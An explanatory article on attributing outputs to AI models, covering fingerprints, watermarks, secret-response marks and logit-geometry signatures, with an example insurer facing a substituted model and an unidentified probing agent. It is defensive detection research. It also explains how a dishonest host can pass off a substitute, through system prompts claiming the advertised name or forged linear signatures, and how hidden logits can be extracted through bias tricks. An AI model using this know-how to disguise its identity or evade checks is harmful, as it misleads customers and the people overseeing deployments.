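# Recognising which AI model produced an output, to detect tampering, errors and breaches

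## What a model's signature is and what it is for

Model attribution means identifying which AI model produced a text, a set of answers or a series of actions. It is needed mostly because of how people buy AI. Few customers hold a copy of the language model they use. Instead, they send text to an endpoint, a network address where a company runs the model, and receive text back. They request a model by name, but nothing in the exchange proves that the named model wrote the reply (Bruckner, *One Token Is Enough*, 2026). Many products also chain several models from different companies, and the final answer rarely shows which model did what.

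For example, an insurer might handle claims with such a chain. A reader model extracts the facts from the claimant's letters and repair bills. A search tool, which is ordinary software, fetches the passages of the policy that apply. An assessor model uses the facts and the policy text to determine what the insurer owes, and a writer model drafts the letter to the claimant. Each of these four is a component of the system.

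Suppose three things go wrong. First, the company that hosts the assessor starts serving a cheaper model under the old name without announcing it. Second, the insurer sends a letter offering 4,100 euros on a repair bill of 1,400, so some component has introduced a wrong figure. Third, the insurer finds in its logs a stream of requests that no customer typed. They come from an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools over several steps, which is probing the claims system from outside, and nobody knows whose model drives it.

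In each case, someone wants to identify a model from the evidence. They could do this with a *signature*, which is any measurable property of a model's outputs, behaviour or weights that points to that model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "implicit identity" for much the same idea, a characteristic that is not directly visible but that a test can confirm.

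### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, give the standard description. The model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. The final layer multiplies *h* by a large table of numbers *W* and adds a second list *b*, which yields one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

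p(next token | text so far) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software then draws one token at random in those proportions, which is called *sampling*, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Before applying softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities in this example become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and near zero the software picks the most likely token almost every time. Some endpoints also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of these probabilities, with the text.

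Because of the random draw, an untouched model can give two different answers to the same question, so one unexpected answer doesn't prove that a different model produced it.

Training sets the model's *weights*, which are the numbers in *W*, *b* and all the other layers. People also change models after release. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on new examples. *Quantisation* stores the weights with fewer bits, which reduces the computing resources needed to run the model and slightly changes its behaviour. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can reproduce some of the teacher's behaviour even if its weights are quite different.

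Checkers differ in how much of this they can see. *White-box access* includes the weights. *Black-box access* means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. Liu and colleagues put *grey-box access* between the two, for a checker who gets limited internal information. The developer of the assessor has white-box access to it, while the insurer has black-box access. The insurer has less than black-box access to the agent in the logs, since it sees only the requests that happen to arrive.

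### Asking the model for its name

The easiest test is to ask the assessor what model it is, but the answer is weak evidence, partly because models often get it wrong. The taxonomy of identity confusion in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) has a category for models that claim to be another model when asked directly. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) put the question to 16 models indirectly, hiding it in stories, unrelated tasks and pictures, and asking up to three follow-up questions when a model evaded it. MiniMax-M2.5 flatly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did.

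Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, since a student model trained on a teacher's answers may also learn the teacher's name. This is unconfirmed, because they did not test known teacher–student pairs and the rate can fall steeply from one version to the next (from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6), which they tentatively attribute to stronger identity training. They also wrote their prompts to trip models up, so 82% is not an estimate of how often models fail on a plain question. Models can still misidentify themselves often when asked plainly. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

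The other weakness is that whoever runs the endpoint can dictate the answer. The operator can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the customer's text, and in Tian's experiments one such prompt made every substitute model claim the advertised name. The insurer would therefore get the right name from both an honest host and a cheating one, and a wrong name may only mean that the genuine model misidentified itself.

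### Kinds of signature

A *fingerprint* is a signature that a model has without anyone adding it. The checker recognises it by comparing outputs with reference measurements of known models. In a simple example from Bruckner, Qwen3-Max was asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100 and answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner attributes these preferences, which nobody designed, to a combination of how a model splits text into tokens, what its training data contained and how the developer tuned it afterwards.

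Tian's main result is that a model's fingerprint depends on the history the model is responding to as well as on the model itself. When one model takes over a conversation that another began, its replies drift towards the earlier model's style. A text classifier detected 97% of cases where DeepSeek stood in for Claude Sonnet, but only 72% after such a handover. The experiments used chats rather than chains like the insurer's, but the assessor also works from text that another model wrote, so reference answers from an empty conversation may not describe it.

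A *watermark* is a statistical signal deliberately added to content as it is generated, usually by biasing the choice of tokens in a pattern too slight for a reader to notice. Someone with the key can test a text for this pattern without access to the model, because the watermark is in the text itself.

The owner puts a *secret-response mark* in the model itself by training it to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes how the owner checks a suspect model by sending it the secret prompts and claiming ownership if the matching replies come back. The owner must be able to query the model, so this test can't be used on a letter alone.

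The last kind comes from the arithmetic of the final layer. The hidden state *h* has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits *Wh* + *b* must satisfy constraints set by the weights. These constraints are a *geometric signature*. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses an ellipse-shaped constraint, which can identify a model with high certainty even if its provider never meant to sign its outputs. But the checker needs log-probabilities, and when the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to them, for a handful of models.

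The literature uses "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues note that one paper calls the secret-response mark, a trained reply to a secret trigger, "instructional fingerprinting", while another calls it "backdoor watermarking". Surveys also define the terms by different criteria. Liu and colleagues call any deliberately added signal a watermark and consider the label "fingerprint" misleading for it. Xu and colleagues define the terms by purpose. They call anything that identifies a model a fingerprint, "intrinsic" if the model simply has it and "invasive" if the owner added it, and use "text watermarking" for methods that trace content. A claim that "fingerprints survive fine-tuning" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of signal the experimenters tested.

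### Identification, verification and lineage

People who ask "which model is this?" may want any of three things, and evidence good enough for one can be useless for another.

*Identification* means deciding which of several candidates produced the evidence. The insurer wants to do this for the agent in its logs, choosing the most likely from a list of models that could plausibly drive such an agent. A classifier that must choose from the list will pick a model even when the true one is missing. The wrong figure in the letter is also partly an identification problem, with a much shorter list, but knowing which model wrote a sentence is not enough to show where the error in it came from.

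*Verification* means deciding whether the evidence came from one claimed model. This is the insurer's question about the assessor. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, by sending them questions whose answers differ from model to model. An endpoint that claimed to serve GPT-4o-mini behaved more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with freely available weights. Ordinary quality checks might have missed this. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and the official GPT-4o-mini 44.61%. The gap was large only on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

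*Lineage* is the relation between a model and the models that people derive from it by further training, merging or compression. Xu and colleagues describe how a small team released Llama3-V in 2024 as its own work, although it was derived from another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. After public scrutiny, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew Llama3-V. A strict verification test would have been the wrong tool here, since the two models were not the same and nobody claimed they were.

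### Measuring the errors

A signature test can give a *false match*, which attributes evidence to a model that did not produce it, or a *false miss*, which fails to attribute evidence to the model that did. In the insurer's check on the assessor, a false match leaves the cheap substitute in place, and a false miss leads the insurer to accuse an honest host.

Bruckner's study shows how the two trade off. He asked 165 models for ten one-word answers (a random number, a colour, an animal, a coin flip and so on) in four languages, up to 30 times each, which gave forty sets of answers per model. He measured the distance between two models as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers, averaged over the sets. It is 0 when the answers follow the same distribution and 1 when they have no answer in common. For each of the 165 genuine trials, he split one model's answers in half and measured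 the distance between the halves. For each of the 27,060 impostor trials, he compared half of one model's answers with half of another's.

The checker accepts a claimed identity when the distance falls below some threshold. A lower threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. At one threshold, the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine models rejected, and this share is called the *equal error rate*. Bruckner's was 7.3% with all forty sets of answers, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one.

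That is impressive for answers of a single word, but not accurate enough to support an accusation. Suppose an insurer checked 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 served a substitute, with both error rates at 7.3%. It would catch about 46 substitutes and wrongly flag about 69 honest hosts, so three in five alarms would be false. The equal error rate is useful for comparing methods, but for practical use Liu and colleagues recommend first fixing the highest tolerable rate of false matches, then reporting how many true claims the test still accepts. The genuine trials were also relatively easy, since both halves came from the same mix of servers. When Bruckner compared the same model at two different providers, the median distance rose from 0.140 to 0.227, still well below the 0.463 typical of two different models.

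The same data are less reliable for identifying lineage. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, he was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base, was closest to three DeepSeek models, as expected. But a documented Llama derivative from Nvidia was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner thinks heavy further training had overwritten the inherited habits.

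### Signatures on files

"Signature" also has an older, stricter meaning in computing. A developer can cryptographically sign a file of weights by using a secret key to compute a value from the file's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check this value against the file. The check fails if the file has been altered, and forging a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible in practice.

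This shows whether a file is the one the developer released, but not which file a server is running. The assessor's host could keep a correctly signed copy of the genuine model on disk and send the insurer's claims to a cheaper model. A signature in the model's behaviour addresses that gap, but with less certainty. Liu and colleagues describe attribution by fingerprint as generally probabilistic, without a cryptographic guarantee. According to its own paper, even the ellipse lacks such a guarantee, because the difficulty of forging it grows only polynomially, whereas cryptography relies on problems whose known solutions require an infeasible amount of computation as the key gets longer.

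### Signatures that break and signatures that last

The insurer wants the signature to stop matching when anyone changes the model, however slightly. A quantised assessor, or one that the host has fine-tuned to reject more claims, should set off an alarm. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. With white-box access, the model's owner searches for prompts whose outputs react strongly to small changes in the weights, and records which tokens the untouched model could plausibly produce at chosen positions. The checker later sends the prompts to the endpoint and counts any token outside the recorded set as tampering. With five prompts, the method caught at least 99.2% of the alterations tested, which included fine-tuning, compression and planted backdoors.

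Such a test must not flag a harmless setting as an attack. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) deals with temperature, which changes the probabilities without changing the weights. Temperature raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one. If no power can account for the returned tokens, something other than the temperature has changed.

By contrast, a developer who suspects that a rival's product is a copy of its own model needs a signature that survives changes, because the copyist will probably have fine-tuned or compressed the model. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* ties the signature to a whole domain of prompts, such as anything in French, instead of a few exact phrases, and reports 100% detection after fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning (the removal of some of the weights). Tamper-detection experiments also fine-tune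 and compress models, but they count as successful when the signature changes.

Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between ownership claims, which concern a model's lineage, and tamper detection, which concerns changes to one particular deployed model. The ellipse signature disappears when anyone modifies the parameters. Its paper lists this as a shortcoming, but it would be an advantage for the insurer. A durable secret-response mark would still confirm the assessor's identity after the host had retrained the model to reject claims.

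## Fingerprints in what a model writes, chooses and does

The insurer did not build any of the models it wants to recognise, so it can't count on anyone having added a mark for it to find. It has to rely on fingerprints, which exist only if models differ in ways an outsider can measure. Such differences can't be assumed. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that language models share an architecture, learn by predicting the next token, and train on heavily overlapping text such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

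### Why similar models behave differently

Sun and colleagues sent the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples, on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model from a single response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

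To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the texts and repeated the experiment. Shuffling the words of each response barely lowered the accuracy. This means much of the fingerprint is in which words a model uses. Content matters too, because accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the responses. For instance, ChatGPT tended to give longer, more detailed explanations than Claude, which was more direct.

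Much of the difference probably arises late in training. Developers first train a base model to continue ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions. With four open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), the classifier scored 87.3% on the base versions and 96.3% on the instruction-trained ones, though the comparison is loose because the base models received different prompts. Sampling settings are much harder to detect. When Sun and colleagues tried to tell which of two sampling methods had produced a response from one Llama model, they were right at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% by chance.

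Models can differ most when a question has many equally good answers, as with Bruckner's random numbers. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked models 20 times each to pick a colour of the rainbow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash picked red every time, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 picked blue every time. The models may differ this much because training pushes them towards the same answer when one answer is correct, and this question has no correct answer.

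Agents may also be distinguishable by the steps they take, even when they deliver the same fix. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents the same small bug to fix. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the edited file again before replying, and MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests. These are single runs, chosen as illustrations.

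A model's errors can reveal how it splits text into tokens. Model families do this differently, so one model may miscopy a string that another copies easily. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) asked agents to pass a tool an identifier that contained an invisible character. GPT-4o usually copied it correctly. Two Llama-3 models often added a stray line break, and the tool rejected the call. These two models use the same tokeniser but responded to the rejection differently. The 8-billion-parameter model tended to cut the string short and fail again, while the 70-billion-parameter model more often encoded the character properly and succeeded.

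### The recognition procedure

The checker first chooses inputs that bring out such differences. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) look for queries that maximise the average distance between different models' answers while minimising the average distance between one model's answers under different instructions and sampling settings. Asking about the size of the training set works well, because models often make up a figure that differs from model to model. A query that is weak alone can still be worth including, since it may separate two models that no other query separates.

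Small changes in a question's wording can greatly affect how well it tells models apart. When Yan and colleagues asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models in their example chose the lion in all 20 trials. When the prompt was "Choose one African animal", their answers diverged completely. Removing a popular option can have the same effect. When asked to choose a board-game token, all four models chose the meeple, a small wooden figure. Without that option, GPT-5.6-Luna nearly always chose the knight, Claude Sonnet 5 the thimble, Gemini-3.7-Flash the cone and Kimi-K2.6 the car.

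Yan and colleagues automated the search for such questions. Seven models listed possible answers to 275 candidate questions, and the researchers ranked the questions by how little the lists overlapped. Another language model then removed options from the top 30 questions in up to 12 rounds, guided by how well the remaining options separated the seven models. This raised the average accuracy of a single question from 47.2% to 67.2%.

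Next, the checker gives every candidate the inputs many times, ideally under the conditions in which the evidence will be produced, and condenses each candidate's answers into a profile. For multiple-choice questions, the profile is a table of frequencies. Free text needs more processing. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which reran LLMmap, describes how the released software turns each of eight query-response pairs into 2,048 numbers. A neural network then condenses all eight sets into a profile of 384 numbers, and the software compares profiles by the angle between them.

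The checker can then match new evidence to a candidate either by calculating how likely each candidate was to produce it, or by using a classifier trained on examples to tell the candidates apart. Either way, the checker must decide whether to allow the answer "none of these". A *closed-set* test always picks one of the candidates, on the assumption that the true model is among them. If the true model may be missing, the checker can use an *open-set* test, which rejects even the best candidate if the match is too poor.

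### Two lions

The answers to "Choose one African animal" make a convenient example of the likelihood calculation. These are the counts that Yan and colleagues report, with 20 trials per model:

| Answer | Kimi-K2.6 | Gemini-3.7-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Elephant | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Giraffe | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
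| Buffalo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhino | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an unknown agent answers "lion", and the checker wants to compare Kimi with Gemini. The raw frequencies are 20/20 and 3/20, but 20 trials are too few to prove that Kimi never picks anything else. Yan and colleagues therefore add one to every count, which is called Laplace or add-one smoothing. With six options, the estimated probability of an answer becomes

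(count + 1) / (20 + 6)

This gives 21/26 for Kimi and 4/26 for Gemini, so one "lion" answer favours Kimi by 21 to 4, or about 5 to 1. If the agent answers "lion" again in a separate session, the checker multiplies the ratios to get (21/4) × (21/4), or about 28 to 1. In practice the software adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking and avoids very small numbers.

If the second answer is "zebra" instead, its probability is 1/26 for Kimi and 18/26 for Gemini. Together, the two answers favour Gemini by 72 to 21. Without smoothing, Kimi's probability for "zebra" would have been zero, and a single "zebra" would have ruled Kimi out, however many times the model answered "lion".

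Multiplying is valid only if the answers are independent, meaning that once the model and the question are fixed, knowing the first answer doesn't help to predict the second. An agent that remembers choosing the lion may repeat itself, in which case the second "lion" adds almost nothing and 28 to 1 greatly overstates the evidence. An instruction in the agent's system prompt could also push all its answers the same way. Yan and colleagues state the independence assumption. They also asked ten different questions in sequence, with the earlier questions and answers still in view, and still identified all seven models correctly after three such rounds. So some dependence is tolerable if the questions differ.

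The ratio also compares only Kimi and Gemini. A third model that always chose the lion would fit the evidence as well as Kimi does, and more lions would not help the checker tell them apart. The probability that the agent runs on Kimi also depends on how likely each model was beforehand, so the 28 to 1 ratio alone can't give it. If the checker had good reason to think Gemini was 28 times as likely beforehand, two lions would make the two models equally likely.

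### How well it works on text and choices

Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap to identify the model in applications that users can reach only through a chat window. With eight queries, it picked the right one of 42 model versions more than 95% of the time. The versions included pairs as close as two editions of Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can take in. Sun and colleagues reached 97.1%, but with only five models to choose from, which is a much easier task.

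Yan and colleagues designed their method for websites that agents visit. Such a website can't question the model freely and sees only what the agent submits, so they disguised their questions as a verification step, like the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. For each of 25 models, they set aside one response per question for testing and built the model's profile from 50 others, repeating this 1,000 times with different random choices. Ten questions identified the model in 99.0% of trials on average. Some models were identified less often, such as Grok-4.5 at 93.4%, and it took 21 questions to bring every model to about 99%.

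In that experiment, the evidence and the references came from the same round of questioning, which makes recognition easier. A more realistic trial ran seven models in each of four existing agents. Each agent asked for a weather report and had to answer the questions first. On average, the method identified the correct model 94.1% of the time with ten answers and 99.7% with thirty, choosing from seven candidates rather than 25. When Claude Sonnet 5 ran in the agent OpenClaw, ten answers identified it only 67.1% of the time, compared with 96.5% for thirty. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues suspect that this notice shifted the model's choices.

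### How well it works on actions

An agent's model works inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools and instructions and runs the loop of action and feedback. Wang and colleagues tested whether the model is still recognisable through this layer. Their method, LIDAR, sets three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- a bug to fix, with or without an explicit instruction to run the tests
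- a bug to fix where the first test run works normally or fails with a temporary error
- a function to change where the supplied tests agree with the instructions or contradict them

The six runs yield 272 measurements, such as whether the agent checked its work after the last edit. The method compares these with 15 reference samples per model, weighting the differences to account for how much the measurements normally vary and correlate. Among 24 models, it identified the right one in 91.4% of trials in the harness OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. Removing the task with contradictory tests reduced accuracy the most, so how a model handles a conflict seems especially useful for identifying it.

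Wang and colleagues also ran LLMmap inside the same harnesses, where it reached only 45% to 57%. Queries that work well in a chat window are evidently much less useful when they have to pass through an agent's instructions and tools. Wang and colleagues had to adapt LLMmap to their setting, and its developers might have got better results, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

AgentTrace uses only errors and repairs. Zhao and colleagues prepared 100 awkward strings, pooled 50 of them to build each model's profile and tested on the other 50. The profile records how likely the model is to fail in a certain way at first, and then how likely each repair is given the previous one. This treats the sequence as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current one. The checker adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts for length, so that one long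 series of retries can't decide the result.

The method identified the right one of six models in 96.0% of trials with 50 strings, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one. Accuracy depended heavily on the order of repairs. Counting the repairs without their order gave 77.0%, and using only the first outcome gave 66.8%. For two models of the same family, the first outcome did no better than chance, as expected with a shared tokeniser. The method depends on tools that reject malformed input and report the error. If the harness silently cleans up strings before they reach the tool, part of the signal is lost.

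In all these experiments, the checker chose what to ask the model. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) instead recorded what browser agents did on Wikipedia and Amazon, without changing the pages or asking the agents anything. A script logged clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and their timing, and a classifier used 41 measurements from each session.

The headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for Seed-2.0-Lite, the most recognisable model, on one task. F1 is high only if the classifier catches most of a model's sessions and rarely attributes other models' sessions to it. Averaged over all 14 models, F1 was between 73% and 79% on the four tasks, which is ten times better than guessing but much less reliable than the headline figure suggests. The classifier also needs a fairly long session. Average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after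 100.

Timing was the strongest clue, so the classifier could have been recognising the server rather than the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues checked this by running three open models on two kinds of serving software. A classifier trained on one kind still scored 83% to 84% on the other, so the software was not the main source of the signal. They did not vary the servers' hardware or location.

### A model outside the candidate list

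Most of the accuracies above come from closed-set tests. But anyone investigating an unfamiliar agent, such as the one in the insurer's logs, has to consider that it may run on a model nobody has profiled.

Sun and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested only closed sets, in which every output comes from a model on the list. LLMmap has a separate open-set version, which stores profiles so that users can add new models later. Yan and colleagues tested unlisted models by removing some of their 25 models from the list. One test used 20 known models, five unknown ones and a threshold meant to reject 5% of genuine matches. With 30 questions, they recognised 89.9% of the unknown models as unknown and correctly identified 94.7% of the known ones. A more lenient threshold raised correct identification of known models to 98.6%, but one in five unknown models then passed as known.

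The results for coding agents are weaker. Wang and colleagues treated 16 models as known, used four others to tune the rule for rejecting unknown models, and tested it on another four. Depending on the harness, LIDAR accepted and correctly named 71% to 76% of samples from the known models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those from the unknown ones. The paper combines these figures into a "balanced accuracy" of about 80%. LLMmap wrongly accepted at least 90% of the unknown samples in every harness, though its detector was given no examples from unknown models.

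Detecting unfamiliar models through passive observation is still a mostly unsolved problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each of their 14 models out of the classifier's training in turn and measured how well its scores separated that model's sessions from those of familiar models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.60, with GPT-5.4 reaching 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite fell below 0.5 on three of the four tasks, although it was the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it. A classifier can therefore mistake an unfamiliar model for a familiar one even when the unfamiliar model behaves very consistently.

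### A new version of the same model

Neighbouring versions are harder to separate than unrelated models, but often not by much. With ten questions, Yan and colleagues mistook Grok-4.5 for Grok-4.6 in 6.0% of trials and made the opposite error in 4.6%. With 21 questions, both error rates were at most 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues told the two sizes of Llama-3 apart 93% of the time and two sizes of Qwen-2.5 97% of the time. Separating closely related models is harder using ordinary text. Sun and colleagues matched single responses to the correct one of four sizes of Qwen2.5 in 59.8% of cases, against 25% by chance. LLMmap and *Known By Their Actions* also include closely related models in their candidate lists.

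In each of these tests, the checker had reference answers from both versions. It would have none for a newly released version, which makes the problem an open-set one. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this, because all four of their unknown models had relatives on the list. Their error rates of 12% to 15% are therefore a rough guide to how often a new release might be mistaken for an older relative or another known model. Zhao and colleagues did not test unseen versions and list this as future work.

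A checker who knows that a new model has been released can easily profile it with existing questions. Yan and colleagues tried their questions on 18 models they had not used to design them, and identified these models 98.8% of the time with ten questions. They estimate that profiling one more model costs between $4.50 and $16.90.

### A system prompt that changes the style

LLMmap's developers designed it to work with unknown system prompts, and they report that it does. Zhao and colleagues prompted every substitute model to pose as GPT-4o, and their method's accuracy stayed above 94% under all three kinds of system prompt they tried. A text-based comparison classifier was only 29.6% accurate when the models posed as GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues tested six models with a prompt that suppressed or altered the models' statements about their identity. LIDAR's accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode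 and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-swe-agent.

However, a prompt that hides a model's name may change nothing else. Sun and colleagues asked four models for short answers or for plain text without formatting, putting the request in the user's prompt rather than the system prompt. Accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% for short answers and 91.4% for plain text. Yan and colleagues did not test prompts meant as a disguise, but their agents all had different instructions, and moving from a neutral task to a weather or flight query lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

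The largest effect appeared when Lugoloobi and colleagues told the models to make one short search, go through the results in the order displayed and avoid returning to a page unnecessarily. Average F1 for four models dropped from 92% to 44%. It reached 96% after the classifier was retrained on sessions with the new prompt, so the instruction had changed the fingerprints without erasing them.

A different harness has an even stronger effect. When the same researchers trained a classifier on one browser harness and tested it on another, average F1 for six models fell to between 10% and 21%, with chance at about 17%. Training on sessions from both harnesses restored it to at least 74%. Tian's finding about conversations that change hands is consistent with this. A profile describes a model under certain conditions, and an insurer that doesn't know an attacking agent's harness or instructions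 can't be sure of reproducing those conditions. LIDAR has the same limitation, since it needs separate references for each harness and Wang and colleagues did not test it on an unknown one.

### A student trained on another model's outputs

A fingerprint made up of habits may pass from one model to another through training. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model trained on another's text can inherit many of that model's idiosyncrasies, so they advise caution with such training data. The experiments in *LLMmap*, *CAPTA*, *AgentTrace*, *Who Is Behind the Harness?* and *Known By Their Actions* measure how well models can be told apart, but not how often a model trained this way is mistaken for the model it learned from. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether someone could deliberately train a model to imitate another.

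Some related evidence comes from derived models, which start from a parent's weights and not just its outputs. *Beyond QA Matching* used LLMmap to try to identify the parents of 22 such models. LLMmap ranked the true parent first for five and in the top three for eleven. Methods designed for lineage can do much better. *DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines responses to trigger prompts with answers to knowledge questions, and reports a score above 0.99 out of 1 for matching fine-tuned, compressed and safety-trained variants to four base models. Neither result shows what happens with a student that shares no weights with its teacher. If the student has picked up enough of the teacher's habits, a closed-set test that lists the teacher but not the student will misidentify the student as the teacher, and more questions of the same kind may only make that wrong answer look more certain.

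## Signatures in the geometry of a model's output scores

A model's final layer constrains the output scores (logits) it can produce, and these constraints are the model's geometric signature. A student model can pick up its teacher's habits, but it has a different final layer, and therefore a different signature, unless it began as a copy of the teacher. A checker who can see the scores behind a reply can test them against these constraints, often using the scores for just one token.

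Checking these signatures requires the model's output probabilities, but a finished text records only the tokens drawn from them. The signatures therefore can't show which model wrote the insurer's letter or sent the requests in its logs. They could help identify the assessor's model if its host returns log-probabilities along with the answers.

### Scores on a plane

Suppose a toy model has a hidden state with two entries, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and a vocabulary of three tokens, to which its final layer gives the logits 3*h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₁ + *h*₂. The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) then produces the logits (1.8, 0.8, 1.4). For every hidden state, the third logit equals the second plus a third of the first, so all the model's outputs lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. The output (1.8, 0.8, 2.0) is off that plane, so this model can't have produced it.

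The same thing happens in real models, with more dimensions. Pythia-70m, a small open model, has 512 entries in its hidden state and 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary. Its logits therefore lie in a 512-dimensional subspace of a 50,304-dimensional space. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proposed using this subspace, now called the model's *linear signature*, to identify a model.

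A checker can find the subspace without seeing the weights. If the hidden state has *d* entries, any *d* independent outputs span the subspace, and every later output is a weighted sum of those *d*. The checker finds the weighted sum closest to a new output and measures the remaining difference, without needing to know the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues tried this with an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70m (a copy of the weights saved during training). The output fitted that checkpoint and none of the others, including the ones saved just before and just after.

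Checking a model through an endpoint presents two obstacles. The first is that the endpoint returns log-probabilities instead of logits. Each log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so subtracting the average from all the scores removes the constant. The second and bigger obstacle is that endpoints usually return scores for only the few most likely tokens. But some let the customer add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias makes those tokens the most likely, so the endpoint returns their scores, and the checker can then calculate their original probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and five returned at a time, recovering one complete output takes about 25,000 calls.

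Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the whole subspace of a model like OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 if the endpoint always returned the same scores for the same request, and about $2,700 if the scores varied, as OpenAI's did. From nearly 6,000 outputs, they estimated that the subspace had at most about 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true number was 4,096, a more common size, and that some faulty outputs had inflated the count.

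Owners can use the same calculation to look for copies. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) measures how far a suspect model's outputs lie from the subspace of the owner's final layer, *W*. If the copyist has fine-tuned the final layer, the subspace moves and this test fails. But LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, changes a table of weights only by adding another table of low rank, which can move the subspace in only a few directions. Yang and Wu therefore also count how many dimensions the suspect's outputs add to those of the owner's layer. They tested Gemma, whose hidden state has 2,048 entries. A LoRA update of rank 16 can add at most 16 dimensions, whereas an unrelated model of the same size could add up to 2,048.

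The linear signature cannot detect changes that leave *W* the same, because the subspace depends only on *W*. If a model's logits change while its subspace stays the same, Finlayson and colleagues infer that someone has altered a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only part of the model. The assessor's host could retrain the earlier layers to reject more claims, and the linear signature would still match.

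The signature is also easy to copy, because anyone who has collected enough outputs to check it can construct new scores that satisfy it. A cheating host could take the scores from a cheaper model, move them to the nearest point in the advertised model's subspace and return the result.

### From a sphere to an ellipse

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, a later paper by the same three researchers, describes a constraint that is much harder to copy. It arises because almost all current language models *normalise* their internal vector just before the final layer, which means that they rescale the vector to a fixed length and keep its direction. The usual method divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries. In units where the fixed length is 1, the result is a vector *u* on a sphere of radius 1.

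The model then multiplies each entry of *u* by a learned number, adds another learned number and applies the final layer. If γ and β are the lists of learned numbers and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the logits are

ℓ = *W*(γ ⊙ *u* + β)

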